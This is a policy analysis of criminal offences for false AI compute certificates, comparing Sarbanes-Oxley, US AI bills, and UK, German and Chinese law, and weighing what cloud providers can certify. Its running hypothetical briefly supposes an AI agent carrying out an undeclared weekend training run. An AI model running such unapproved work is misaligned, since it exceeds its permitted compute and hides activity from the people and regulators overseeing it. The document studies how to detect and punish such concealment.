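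The hardest case is the executive who ignored the warning. Many people would call that reckless, and a law could punish recklessness. But an officer at a company with 12 million chip-hours a quarter will see many warnings, most of them false alarms, and a jury that already knows which one was real may judge the officer harshly. If Annex C requires someone to follow up unexplained chip time, the certificate's statement about the inquiry covers some of these cases.

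### Whether silence is an offence

Business Crimes Bulletin noted that Section 906 sets penalties for certifying falsely but none for failing to certify. This would be strange, because an executive who knew the accounts were false could be safer filing nothing than signing.

Biden wrote to the Attorney General and the chairman of the SEC about this in October 2002. Daniel Bryant, an assistant attorney general, replied on 26 December, and Biden, in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*, later put the letter into the Congressional Record. Bryant's argument had three steps:

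1. Section 906 requires a certificate with each periodic report.
2. Another part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act treats any violation of the act as a violation of the Securities Exchange Act.
3. The Securities Exchange Act makes wilful violations a crime.

An executive who wilfully fails to file can therefore be prosecuted. Bryant quoted a maximum of 10 years and $1 million, but his department's guidance from August shows that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had raised the limits for individuals to 20 years and $5 million. If he was right about the rest, wilfully failing to file carries the same maximum penalty as wilfully lying.

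The SEC reached a similar result by different means. Its 2003 proposed rule stated that a report without its certificate would be incomplete, which would itself breach the Securities Exchange Act. The American Bar Association's committee asked the SEC to withdraw that statement, partly because a signatory might be unavailable for a few days when a report was due. The committee also objected to Biden's attempts to explain section 906 after it had passed, arguing that courts should give such statements no weight.

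Bryant's reading seems sound, but it was the view of the department that would bring the prosecutions, and he had to combine parts of two statutes to reach it. A foreign government reading an AI implementing law should not have to piece together statutes to learn that failing to certify is a crime. The law should state that offence explicitly, next to the offence of certifying falsely.

### The Scrushy case

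Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an American healthcare company, and was its chief executive. In October 2003 a grand jury indicted him on 85 counts over an alleged scheme to inflate the company's share price. A revised indictment in September 2004 had 58 counts, and counts 27 to 29 charged him with wilful false certification under section 906.

Scrushy asked the court to dismiss those three counts, arguing that section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal statute must let ordinary people understand what it forbids and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. He argued that "fairly presents" and "in all material respects" were too unclear to meet that standard, and that "willfully certifies" described no crime because certifying is an innocent act.

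Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected the challenge on 23 November 2004 in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, the first ruling on the question by any court. She found that long use by accountants, auditors and courts had given these phrases a settled meaning, and that the materiality test protects people from punishment for trivial errors. Many criminal statutes attach "willfully" to innocent acts such as assisting or advising. The closest parallel she found was a tax offence, in force since 1954, of wilfully signing a return under penalty of perjury without believing it to be true.

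Her reasoning would only partly support an AI offence. Section 906 survived because it used words that already had a legal history. "Training run" has no such history, and no court has considered what a competent verifier would find important. A challenge to the AI offence would therefore have a better chance of succeeding, which is another reason for the law to define its counting rules in detail and list errors that are always material.

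Scrushy lost the motion, but the ruling left prosecutors with a heavy burden. They had accepted in their brief that they must prove he knew the report contained materially false information, falsely certified it as accurate, knew the law forbade this, and specifically intended to break the law. Bowdre adopted this as a fair summary. Elsewhere in the ruling, she said "willfully" meant deliberately and not by accident, which would have been much easier to prove.

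In 2005 a jury in Birmingham, Alabama, acquitted Scrushy on every charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* describes extensive evidence and a series of guilty pleas by HealthSouth's financial executives. By then he faced about three dozen charges, and the newspaper mentions only one under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the case had apparently narrowed since the ruling. The jurors had to complete a 37-page verdict form. Steven Smith, a litigator at Bryan Cave, thought the charges had blended together and that prosecutors should bring fewer.

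Scrushy's acquittal is weak evidence against section 906, because the other charges failed too. Timothy Hoeffner, of the law firm Saul Ewing, said that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, finding that he had certified falsely would have been the next logical step. But the certificate was supposed to make it harder for a chief executive to blame subordinates, and in this case it did not secure a conviction. Even with a signature showing that an executive accepted responsibility for a report, prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew.

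At X, the chief executive learned of the weekend run from the head of infrastructure. If they spoke without witnesses, the trial would depend on which of them the jury believed, and the head of infrastructure may have made a deal with prosecutors to avoid a charge. A written warning would be far better evidence. The supporting statements that X's other executives sign would also help if the chief executive had to initial each one before signing the main certificate. If any of those statements disclosed the run, the chief executive would find it hard to claim ignorance, but if none did, the prosecutor would again have to rely on testimony.

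### How a treaty can require the offence

The MIRI draft does not oblige states to punish false declarations, but an agreement could do so (the wording is only an illustration):

> Each Party shall make it a criminal offence for an officer to sign a certificate under this Agreement knowing that it is materially false. The maximum penalty shall be at least five years' imprisonment.

There is precedent for a treaty that reaches into company paperwork, since Article 8 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention deals with false company records.

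The parties would have to decide how much freedom each state has in setting penalties. If the text required only "effective penalties", one state could imprison lying executives while another fined their companies. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, so a certificate from the second state would give its treaty partners less assurance, even if the wording were identical. The agreement could avoid the most obvious imbalance by requiring every state to set a maximum prison sentence of at least a given length, although judges could still pass light sentences.

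An agreement cannot force a state to prosecute anyone. Juries may also acquit, as in Scrushy's case, and a treaty should not guarantee convictions. But the agreement could require each state to report every suspected false certificate and explain any decision not to bring charges. The other parties could then notice if a government never brought charges.

### AI bills in the United States

American legislators have proposed parts of such an offence for AI. The table compares three bills, none of which is law.

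| Bill | False statement | Breaking the rules | Failing to file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, version of June 2024 | Perjury for certificates | Civil penalty | Civil penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Civil penalty | Civil penalty, but prison for wilfully violating an emergency order | Civil penalty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Not in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison | Not in the sponsors' summary |

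The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closest to requiring an officer certificate. The version of 5 June 2024 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to file a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. A later version replaced this with a statement of compliance, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

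The perjury certificate would have covered some difficult judgements. One duty was not to train a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use it to cause critical harm. Two competent officers could disagree about that given the same test results. A prosecutor would have had to show that the officer did not believe the certificate, which is much harder than comparing a FLOP figure with a log.

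The bill made some allowance for honest mistakes. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that a planned model would lack hazardous capabilities. If the certification was wrong but made in good faith, the developer would still count as compliant, provided it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full requirements.

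Federal legislators have been more cautious about punishing lies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, also applies above 10^26 operations, more than 100 times the size of X's declared run. The bill would forbid developers from knowingly making inaccurate statements in the reports they publish about new models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. False information in a developer's registration would cost $10,000 a day.

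A violation lasting a full year could cost $365 million. The bill's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so a developer in that tier could probably pay that.

The people the bill requires to certify by name work for outside firms. A lead auditor signs the annual audit. For the largest developers, the lead partner of a licensed verification organisation must also certify that its report is accurate and omits nothing material. No executive of the developer has to make an equivalent statement. A verification organisation that fails in its duties can lose its licence, but if a developer's chief executive misled it, only the company would face a civil penalty under the bill.

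The bill's only prison penalty is in its emergency provisions. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed someone else to violate it, would face up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. An executive who ordered engineers to continue a suspended run could go to prison for that order, but the bill has no criminal penalty for falsely telling the government that the run had stopped.

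The harshest bill would punish development itself. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says their bill would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new federal agency has written rules. People who tried to violate or circumvent the bans would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to company decision-makers who violate the law recklessly, and that the bill is still in committee.

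Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, so it may suit a ban on building something dangerous. It would suit quarterly certificates badly, because a cautious officer would fill each one with reservations. These penalties also can't be applied unless the authorities find out about a forbidden project. Their severity gives a guilty company a strong reason to lie in its declarations, and the sponsors' summary lists no separate offence for lying.

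### An illustrative offence

An AI implementing law could use the following clause. "Officer" includes those who sign supporting statements.

> 1. An officer commits an offence by signing a certificate that contains a materially false statement, knowing that the statement is false. The maximum penalty is 10 years' imprisonment.
> 2. An officer who suspected that a statement was false and deliberately avoided finding out counts as knowing that it was false.
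> 3. An officer who learns that a certificate they signed was materially false and deliberately fails to correct it within 14 days commits the same offence.
> 4. An officer whose certificate is due commits an offence by wilfully filing neither the certificate nor a signed notice of the statements they decline to certify. The maximum penalty is 5 years' imprisonment.
> 5. A statement is materially false if there is a substantial likelihood that the truth would have changed what a competent verifier did. An error that moves a run across a threshold or omits a covered cluster is always material.
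> 6. Prosecutors may not use a notice under paragraph 4, or a prompt and honest correction, as evidence against the officer who gave it.

The clause makes knowingly signing a false certificate a single offence, without the two grades in section 906, because nobody has convincingly explained what the higher grade adds. Prosecutors would not have to show that the officer knew lying was a crime. The authority could print the offence and its penalty directly above the signature, so few officers could plausibly claim they didn't know.

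A separate offence elsewhere in the law would cover anyone who knowingly orders a run that the agreement prohibits, whether or not they sign certificates.

### Three objections

Many legal systems protect people from having to give evidence against themselves. If X's chief executive personally ordered an undeclared run, a true certificate would help to convict them of that, while a false certificate or silence would be a new crime. The notice in paragraph 4 is meant to give them a lawful choice by letting them decline, without giving reasons, to certify that there were no other runs. Prosecutors cannot show the notice to a jury, but inspectors can act on it and may well find the run within a week. Countries are likely to differ on whether prosecutors could use what the inspectors found, and some might need to give the officer wider legal protection. Some guilty executives would then go unpunished,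 but this is probably worth accepting in order to learn about their runs, because the agreement depends on early warning.

Others will object that the offence would catch honest people. As written, it requires knowledge of the falsehood, so it does not cover an officer who makes a careless mistake about utilisation. But a criminal investigation is an ordeal even for someone who is never charged, and jurors may assume that a chief executive must have known what was happening on 4,000 chips. Scrushy's acquittal suggests that jurors do not always assume this, though it is only one case. The protection for corrections helps officers who find their own mistakes, but not an officer who first hears of an error from an inspector. That officer's best defence is a record of a serious inquiry.

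The last objection is that existing law already punishes this kind of lie. Hoeffner made a similar point about section 906, calling false certification another variation on the charge that the chief executive committed fraud. That is often true of company accounts, because false figures usually deceive investors. But an undeclared training run may not cause investors any loss. The securities fraud offence that Congress created in 2002 would not cover the lie either, since it requires a scheme connected with a company's securities.

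Another offence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also described in the U.S. Department of Justice's guidance, is a closer match. It carries up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly falsifies a record intending to impede or influence a federal agency's handling of a matter. If X's chief executive deleted the weekend run from Annex B to mislead an American AI authority, prosecutors could probably already use that offence. They would have to prove intent as well as knowledge, and the offence would not apply to a chief executive who simply filed nothing. So the objection has some force in the United States, where the new clause would mainly cover failure to file and remove the need to prove intent.

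## How countries differ in punishing false statements by executives

American prosecutors could probably punish a false AI certificate under existing law, but prosecutors in the other countries that are party to an agreement may not be able to. Suppose Developer X's chief executive knows about the AI agent's weekend run but certifies that no undeclared run took place. Suppose also that X is based in each of four countries in turn, and that each has joined the agreement but not yet created a new offence.

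| Country | Nearest offence | Mental element | Maximum prison term | Who is liable | Does it cover X's certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | False statement to the federal government (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowing and wilful | 5 years | Individual and company | Yes, if a federal authority collects it |
| United Kingdom | False information to the online regulator (Online Safety Act) | Company: knowledge or recklessness. Named manager: failure to take all reasonable steps | 2 years | Individual and company | No, it covers only certain internet services |
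| Germany | False balance-sheet assurance (Commercial Code, section 331a) | Intent, or gross carelessness for a lesser offence | 5 years, or 2 for gross carelessness | Individual | No, it covers only company accounts |
| China | False or missing disclosure (Criminal Law, Article 161) | None stated, presumably intent | 10 years | Responsible individuals and controlling shareholders | Probably not, it protects investors |

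Only the American offence clearly covers a false certification of compliance. Govinfo's *§ 1001. Statements or entries generally* applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, whatever the subject. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley offence on false records, it does not require prosecutors to prove an intent to impede an agency. They might have to prove that the chief executive knew lying was unlawful, if the court read "willfully" as the Supreme Court did in *Bryan*. The maximum fine for an individual is at least $250,000, according to the US Department of Justice's *False Statements*.

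Germany punishes false assurances through separate offences in individual statutes. Lexmea's *§ 331a HGB* lists the provisions of the Commercial Code that the offence covers, all of which concern accounts. The law on company reorganisations, reproduced in lexmea's *UmwG Umwandlungsgesetz*, contains a separate offence punishable by up to three years in prison. Germany would need to add another offence to cover false AI certificates.

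Germany could instead require the officer's certificate to be a sworn or equivalent statement. Under the criminal code (lexmea, *§ 161 StGB*), even a negligent falsehood in such a statement is punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine, unless the person corrects it in time. This exception is sensible and resembles the protection for prompt corrections in the illustrative AI offence. But negligence is a harsh standard for compute figures, since it might make a chief executive criminally liable for trusting faulty monitoring software.

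Article 161 of China's Criminal Law also concerns investors. Its current wording comes from the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020), the law's eleventh amendment. It covers companies that give shareholders and the public false financial reports, or fail to disclose other important information as the law requires. Responsible individuals face up to five years in prison, or five to ten if the circumstances are especially serious. To apply it to a false AI certification, a prosecutor would have to argue that a confidential filing to the government counts as disclosure, and that hiding a two-hour training run was serious enough to be a crime under the article.

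Article 161 sets no penalty for the company that made the false disclosure, but it provides for fining a controlling shareholder that ordered the deception, if that shareholder is a company. If X's 60 percent subsidiary were Chinese and lied on X's instructions, a similar rule for AI would make X liable but not the subsidiary.

The same amendment contains a better model for an AI offence. Under Article 142-1, people who submit false data to register a drug face up to three years in prison if this could seriously endanger health, and three to seven years if it causes serious harm. They are punished for deceiving a regulator into approving a dangerous product, which is much closer to X's case than lying to shareholders.

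### Carelessness and silence

Britain, Germany and China would therefore need new legislation, and their lawyers would probably start from familiar wording. The next table shows the likely result for X's chief executive if each country extended its nearest existing offence to cover AI certificates.

| What the chief executive did | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
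| Knew of the run and signed | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 10 years |
| Ignored a clear warning and signed | Probably no offence | Probably up to 2 years | Up to 2 years, if grossly careless | Probably no offence |
| Signed after a careful inquiry that missed the run | No offence | No offence | No offence | No offence |
| Made sure the company filed nothing | Probably no offence | Fine only | No offence | Up to 10 years |

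All four countries punish an executive who lies deliberately, and none punishes one who took care but got something wrong. They differ on executives who ignored a warning or filed nothing. The American and German offences punish false statements, so an executive who files nothing normally commits neither. The American offence still applies if the silence was part of a scheme to conceal the run. The Chinese article treats a missing disclosure like a false one.

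Maximum sentences are a poor guide to actual punishments. The lawyer Pu, in *证券刑事系列二:违规披露不披露重要信息罪数据、案例与规则*, counts only eight published final judgments under Article 161. The first on the list, from 2012, concerned a company that had concealed guarantees worth slightly more than its net assets. The man who controlled it received a suspended sentence of three months' detention and a fine of 200,000 yuan. That case predates the article's current wording, and Chinese courts do not publish every judgment, so actual punishments may be harsher than these cases suggest.

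Official policy now sounds tougher. In a guiding case, China's Supreme People's Procuratorate (2026), the national prosecution service, calls for strict punishment of senior managers and controllers who commit this crime. It also instructs prosecutors to reconstruct a company's true figures and compare them with the published ones. This method would suit compute declarations well.

### The named manager in the UK Online Safety Act

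Britain's Companies Act has offences for false company filings, but the *Online Safety Act 2023* is more useful here because it lets a regulator ask for a particular person to hold responsible. The act covers services such as social media, search engines and pornography sites. The regulator, Ofcom, can send a company an information notice, which is a legally binding demand for information. The procedure has four steps:

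1. Ofcom specifies what it wants, why, and by when. It can ask for information at regular intervals, so the same mechanism could support a quarterly declaration.
2. Ofcom may require the company to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to be in a position to ensure compliance.
3. The company must tell that manager, and must make sure its answer is accurate in all material respects.
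4. If the company knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is materially false, it commits an offence. The named manager commits a separate offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

The manager can be liable without signing the answer or knowing that it is false. Suppose Ofcom had this power over X, and the compliance team told the chief executive, as X's named manager, that 8,000 chip-hours from one weekend were unexplained. If the chief executive sent the answer without asking about them, X would probably have been reckless and the chief executive would probably have failed to take reasonable steps. Under the illustrative AI offence, which requires knowledge, the chief executive would probably not be convicted.

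If the head of infrastructure had secretly deleted the logs, the outcome would first depend on whether a court treated that person's knowledge as the company's. If it did, the chief executive's liability would depend on whether a reasonable inquiry would have found the deletion. If everyone at X had been honestly and reasonably mistaken, the company would have committed no offence, so the manager would not have either.

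Managers' defences include not knowing that the company had named them and not being a senior manager when the company gave the false answer. If the company failed to answer at all, a manager can argue that they had been in the post too briefly to do anything about it. Officers can also be liable when the company offends with their consent, connivance or neglect, as the law firm RPC explains in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act*. This makes naming a figurehead less attractive, because it does not protect the other officers.

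The UK's Online Safety Act does not require an officer to certify a company's answers, but Ofcom's *online safety information gathering guidance* asks established businesses to have an appropriate senior manager sign off each one. Ofcom says it will consider any failure to do so when deciding on enforcement. Under the guidance, a company that doubts its own figures should explain the problem and add caveats, which lets an honest manager answer without guaranteeing a number they distrust.

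The penalties make silence the safer choice for a guilty manager. A manager who gives a false answer can be imprisoned for up to two years, but one who fails to answer can only be fined, as can the company. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request. Those were regulatory fines, not criminal convictions, but a company that expected the same proportions would expect to pay far less for hiding a breach than for the breach itself.

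Prosecutors can generally use a person's answer as evidence against them only on a charge of giving false information, unless that person contradicts the answer at trial. This protection is worth copying because it would let X's chief executive truthfully declare an illegal run without giving prosecutors a confession they could use to prosecute the run. The illustrative AI offence has a narrower protection, which covers only corrections and notices of what an officer declines to certify. The AI rule should state expressly that it protects the officer as well as the company, since the company does the filing.

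### What EU law adds

If X were German, EU law would apply as well. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that gives it misleading information, but the act does not make the developer's chief executive criminally liable. Criminal law remains mainly a matter for the member states. X could therefore pay a heavy fine for understating its compute, while the person who ordered the lie would face no personal penalty unless a German offence applied.

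The fine would still have some effect, because shareholders who lose money can dismiss executives. But it wouldn't give a foreign government much reason to trust an executive's signature.

If the EU signed an AI agreement as a single party, its treaty partners would rely on 27 national systems of criminal law. In some fields the EU can require its members to create an offence and can set the lowest maximum penalty they may adopt. National parliaments would still write the offence, and national prosecutors would decide when to bring charges.

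### When the executive is abroad

Suppose X is an American company whose chief executive signs the false certificate during a trip to Berlin. The authority receives it in Washington, and the hidden run used chips in a third country. A defence lawyer could dispute which of these places matters.

A statute can settle in advance most of the argument over whether it covers acts abroad. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the offences of giving false information and failing to prevent it apply to acts anywhere in the world, and British courts can treat those acts as if they had happened in the UK. Ofcom can also summon people outside the country for an interview. An AI law should have a similar clause, although it would not ensure that a defendant abroad appears in court.

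If the chief executive stays in Germany, the United States would have to request extradition. Countries commonly extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places, a rule known as dual criminality. The two offences can have different names, so a German court would ask whether German law would punish the equivalent conduct. Section 331a would not, because the certificate was about chips. The court might therefore refuse extradition, even though lying to an American authority is a serious crime in the United States.

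Differences in the required mental state can cause the same problem. If Britain charged an executive with recklessly making a false statement and asked the United States to extradite them, an American court might find that recklessness is not enough under American law. Extradition for staying silent would be even harder, since countries seldom extradite people for an offence that carries only a fine.

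Many countries also refuse to extradite their own nationals. Treaties usually address this by requiring a state to either extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Prosecution then remains possible, but the home prosecutor needs logs and witnesses from abroad and may be reluctant to prosecute an executive of a company the government backs.

Ofcom's experience shows that fines can be hard to collect from companies abroad. It had issued 31 fines against 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, according to a letter from its online safety director to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths 2026, *Online Safety Act*). By 6 October, only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Some companies had deliberately registered in places that publish little about who runs them, and foreign courts do not always recognise British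 judgments.

These were mostly small overseas services, and Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay because they tend to have assets in the UK. A developer with thousands of chips is also hard to hide. Even if the executive has resigned and moved away, the authority could refuse to approve X's next training run until X handed over its records and made its current staff available. That might at least produce enough evidence for a trial elsewhere.

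### Lies told to an international body

Somebody at X might lie directly to visiting inspectors from the Coalition Technical Body, the MIRI draft's secretariat. Section 1001 covers matters within the jurisdiction of the American government, so a defence lawyer would argue that it does not cover answers to an international inspector. The British, German and Chinese offences fit this case no better.

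The simplest solution is for each implementing law to treat a lie to the verifier as a lie to the national authority. The officer could also address the certificate to both the verifier and the authority. A trial would still need evidence from the inspectors. Staff of international bodies often have legal immunity, so the agreement should require the verifier to let its inspectors testify.

Some national laws restrict what even honest officers may tell foreigners. Article 219-1 of China's Criminal Law, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee added in the same amendment, punishes anyone who unlawfully gives trade secrets to a foreign organisation. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. A Chinese officer who describes a new training method to the Technical Body would want a statute that makes the disclosure lawful.

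Regulators also face limits on sharing information. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can share information only with overseas regulators that a minister has listed, and they normally need Ofcom's consent to pass it on. A British AI authority with Ofcom's powers could not lawfully send everything unfiltered to Washington and Beijing, as the MIRI draft would require.

### Three remedies

The parties could write a common offence into the treaty, agree on a minimum penalty, or review each other's laws. The illustrative treaty clause on false certificates combines the first two, with a maximum sentence of at least five years.

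A common offence would help most with extradition, because a court could see that both countries punish the same conduct. The treaty should define materiality and knowledge, including deliberate ignorance, or each country's courts will define them in their own way. It should also make it an offence to deliberately fail to file. States could go further, as Britain might by punishing recklessness, but they should not expect others to extradite people for conduct outside the common offence.

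Requiring countries to set a maximum sentence of at least five years is easier to agree on and check. Britain would have to more than double its maximum for false answers to Ofcom, while the American, German and Chinese maximums already meet the requirement. The requirement would not stop a country with a ten-year maximum from handing out suspended sentences.

Mutual review could address differences in how countries punish false certificates. Officials from other parties would read each country's law and ask how many suspected false certificates it had found, how many cases it had prosecuted and what sentences followed. Parties to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention already review one another in this way. However, reviews are slow, and in an AI review American and Chinese officials would judge each other's prosecutors, which either side could use to embarrass the other. With only a handful of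 large developers, there may also be no cases to review for years, which could mean either that executives are honest or that authorities are not looking for false certificates.

The common offence seems the most valuable of the three, followed by mutual review. The minimum seems less valuable because a maximum penalty is irrelevant in a state that never prosecutes, and a state that does prosecute will probably choose a serious penalty anyway. The minimum is still worth having because it places little burden on states and removes one incentive to move training to a lenient country.

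Many governments would object to all of this on grounds of sovereignty. Deciding what to punish is among the most basic powers of a state, and legislators may resent having a treaty determine who goes to prison. President Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" suggests that such a clause might meet resistance in Washington. There is also a principled objection that prosecutors who have to explain each decision to foreign officials may feel pressure to charge someone on weak evidence.

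The reply is that the treaty would set only a minimum. Each country would pass its own law and try defendants in its own courts under its own rules of evidence, and no one would be tried abroad unless their country had agreed to extradite them. This addresses the complaint about legislation fairly well, but the worry about prosecutors less well. Reviewers should therefore look at closed cases and overall numbers, and stay out of ongoing investigations.

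A state that still refuses to change its law could accept more inspections instead, since its treaty partners would have less reason to trust its certificates.

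## What cloud providers and data-centre operators can certify

Everyone who has signed a certificate so far works for Developer X or its subsidiary, so they have some reason to protect X. But X rents 1,000 of its H100-equivalents from a cloud provider, which keeps its own records of the rental. X can't easily alter those records, so a certificate from one of the provider's executives could expose a false one from X. That executive can truthfully certify only what the provider can see.

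### Who sees what

Up to five parties may be involved in a rented chip, although one company often fills several of these roles.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Building owner | Total electricity use, deliveries of equipment | Which customer is using the chips |
| Chip owner, such as a leasing company | Number, type and serial numbers of the chips | How busy they are, if someone else runs them |
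| Cloud provider | Account details, chips assigned, hours, power use, network traffic | The code, the data and the purpose of the work |
| Reseller, which buys time from a provider and sells it on | The final customer's account details, hours sold | The code, and often the readings from the hardware |
| Customer | Its own code, data and purpose | Other customers' work |

Apart from the customer itself, the cloud provider is the most useful of these to a verifier. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, used privacy policies and six interviews with providers to find out what providers record. Providers already log chip-hours for billing, and power use and network traffic for maintenance. Some also log how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

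Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of the information about who they are, but would find it very difficult or impossible to change the billing record of the hardware they used. A provider therefore knows how much computing it sold better than it knows who bought it. If X rents through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's name, and the reseller would have to certify X's identity.

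### An upper limit from chip-hours

Suppose X rents the 1,000 chips for 5.85 days, the length of its declared run. The provider's records show

1,000 chips × 5.85 days × 24 hours = 140,400 chip-hours

Even if every chip ran at its 16-bit peak throughout, X could not have done more than

140,400 × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, the real total would be about 2 × 10^23. The provider can certify the upper limit without knowing anything about the work, and the limit still holds if there are idle hours, because they only put the real total further below it.

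The limit depends on the number format, however. At the H100's 8-bit peak, it doubles to about 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling. It seems best for the provider to certify the chip type and hours, and for the authority to calculate the limit from them.

The provider also can't certify that X stayed within any limit across all its suppliers. If X had secretly used the rented chips on its declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP for the same 5.85 days, they would have added 2 × 10^23 FLOP and brought the run to the ceiling, and every figure in the provider's certificate would still have been correct. X could also train a model for a week with one provider, save it, and continue with another.

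For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation it uses. A customer with enough chips to reach a threshold within weeks deserves attention even if it leaves before reaching it. The authority and its inspectors still have to add up the totals from different providers.

Upper limits also become less useful as rentals get longer. Over a full quarter, the 16-bit limit for X's rented chips is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times the ceiling, so the hours alone would no longer be enough to show that X stayed under it.

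### Three statements a provider might sign

An implementing law could require any of three statements from a provider's certifying officer, in rising order of difficulty:

1. Supply: the provider supplied these chips to these customers for these hours.
2. Customer checks: the provider identified its large customers and asked whether they were training a model.
3. Guarantee: no customer ran a prohibited training run.

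A provider can honestly sign the supply statement. It rests on billing records that both sides have a reason to check, since the customer would object to paying for too many hours and the provider would lose money by recording too few. If the two colluded to leave a rental out of the records, the building owner's electricity meter might still show that the chips had been in use.

In its statement about customer checks, a provider can honestly certify only what it did. For example, it can certify that it asked a customer about training and was told that the customer was running a customer-service model, but not that this answer was true.

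I don't think a provider could honestly sign the guarantee for most large customers. At 40 percent utilisation, X might have used the 140,400 chip-hours to train a new model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is lawful under the MIRI draft if inspectors approved it. Or X might have used the same amount of computation to fine-tune an old model, which is banned because it is twice the draft's limit for post-training. The chip-hours would be identical, and the power use and network traffic might look much the same. To tell the two apart, the provider would have to know whether X had started from an old model.

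Because the illustrative offence requires knowledge, a provider's officer could safely sign the guarantee while knowing very little, and a foreign government might mistake it for evidence. X's chief executive states flatly that no other run took place only after an inquiry, which a provider's officer cannot match without the power to order a customer to open its files.

The guarantee does work for small customers. Even at their peak 8-bit speed, H100s need at least 1,400 chip-hours to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Eight chips supply about that much in a week. The provider can be sure that a customer who used less did not complete a reportable run on the provider's chips alone.

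A provider's certificate might therefore read as follows (the wording is only an illustration):

> I certify on behalf of the provider that (1) Annex P lists every customer that used more than 1,400 H100-equivalent hours during the quarter, with the chips and hours supplied to each; (2) the provider identified each of these customers and asked whether it had trained a model, and Annex P includes the answers; (3) the provider compared the answers with its usage records, and Annex P lists every mismatch it found; and (4) I know of no customer that carried out a prohibited training run.

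A developer could stay under the 1,400-hour line by splitting a small run between providers, but this would hardly work for a large run. At 40 percent utilisation, a run at the reporting threshold takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which the developer could spread over five or six providers. A run at the ceiling takes about 702,000 chip-hours and would require some 500 providers.

Comparing answers with records is the step most likely to catch a liar. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips steadily busy, with a recognisable pattern of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. A customer-service model would be busier by day than by night and exchange messages with the public. If X claimed to run such a model but its chips showed the pattern of a training run, the provider would have a mismatch to report.

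Providers may respond by measuring less, since an officer who sees no suspicious readings has nothing to report. The law should therefore list the measurements that every provider must keep, because otherwise the most careful providers would run the greatest legal risk.

Many providers are also not independent of their customers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues note the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They warn that such pairs have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from fast progress. A certificate from X's sister company or main investor would therefore add little to X's own certificate. In those cases an outside auditor should check the hours against the electricity bills.

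### Rules and proposals so far

Legislators and officials have come closest to requiring customer checks. None of the measures below implements an AI agreement, and California's never became law.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed in August 2024, before the governor's veto, had a separate section for operators of computing clusters. It covered clusters with fast internal networks and a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator's written procedures had to provide for:

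- recording who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose
- assessing whether it intended to train such a model, and repeating the assessment before each further use on that scale
- keeping the internet addresses and times of access
- keeping records of these steps for seven years and giving them to the Attorney General on request
- being able to shut down the customer's work promptly

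Unlike developers, operators did not have to file a signed statement of compliance. An operator that broke the rules faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 after that, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. The bill's main threshold of 10^26 operations would have left out X's rental, because 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about eight years to reach it.

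The US Commerce Department's proposal went further towards certification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January, would have required American cloud providers to run a customer identification programme. They would have collected every customer's name, address, payment details, email, telephone number and internet addresses. They would have verified the identity only of foreign customers and of foreigners who controlled an account or owned at least 25 percent of the customer. Providers would also have had to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that it was not running such a programme.

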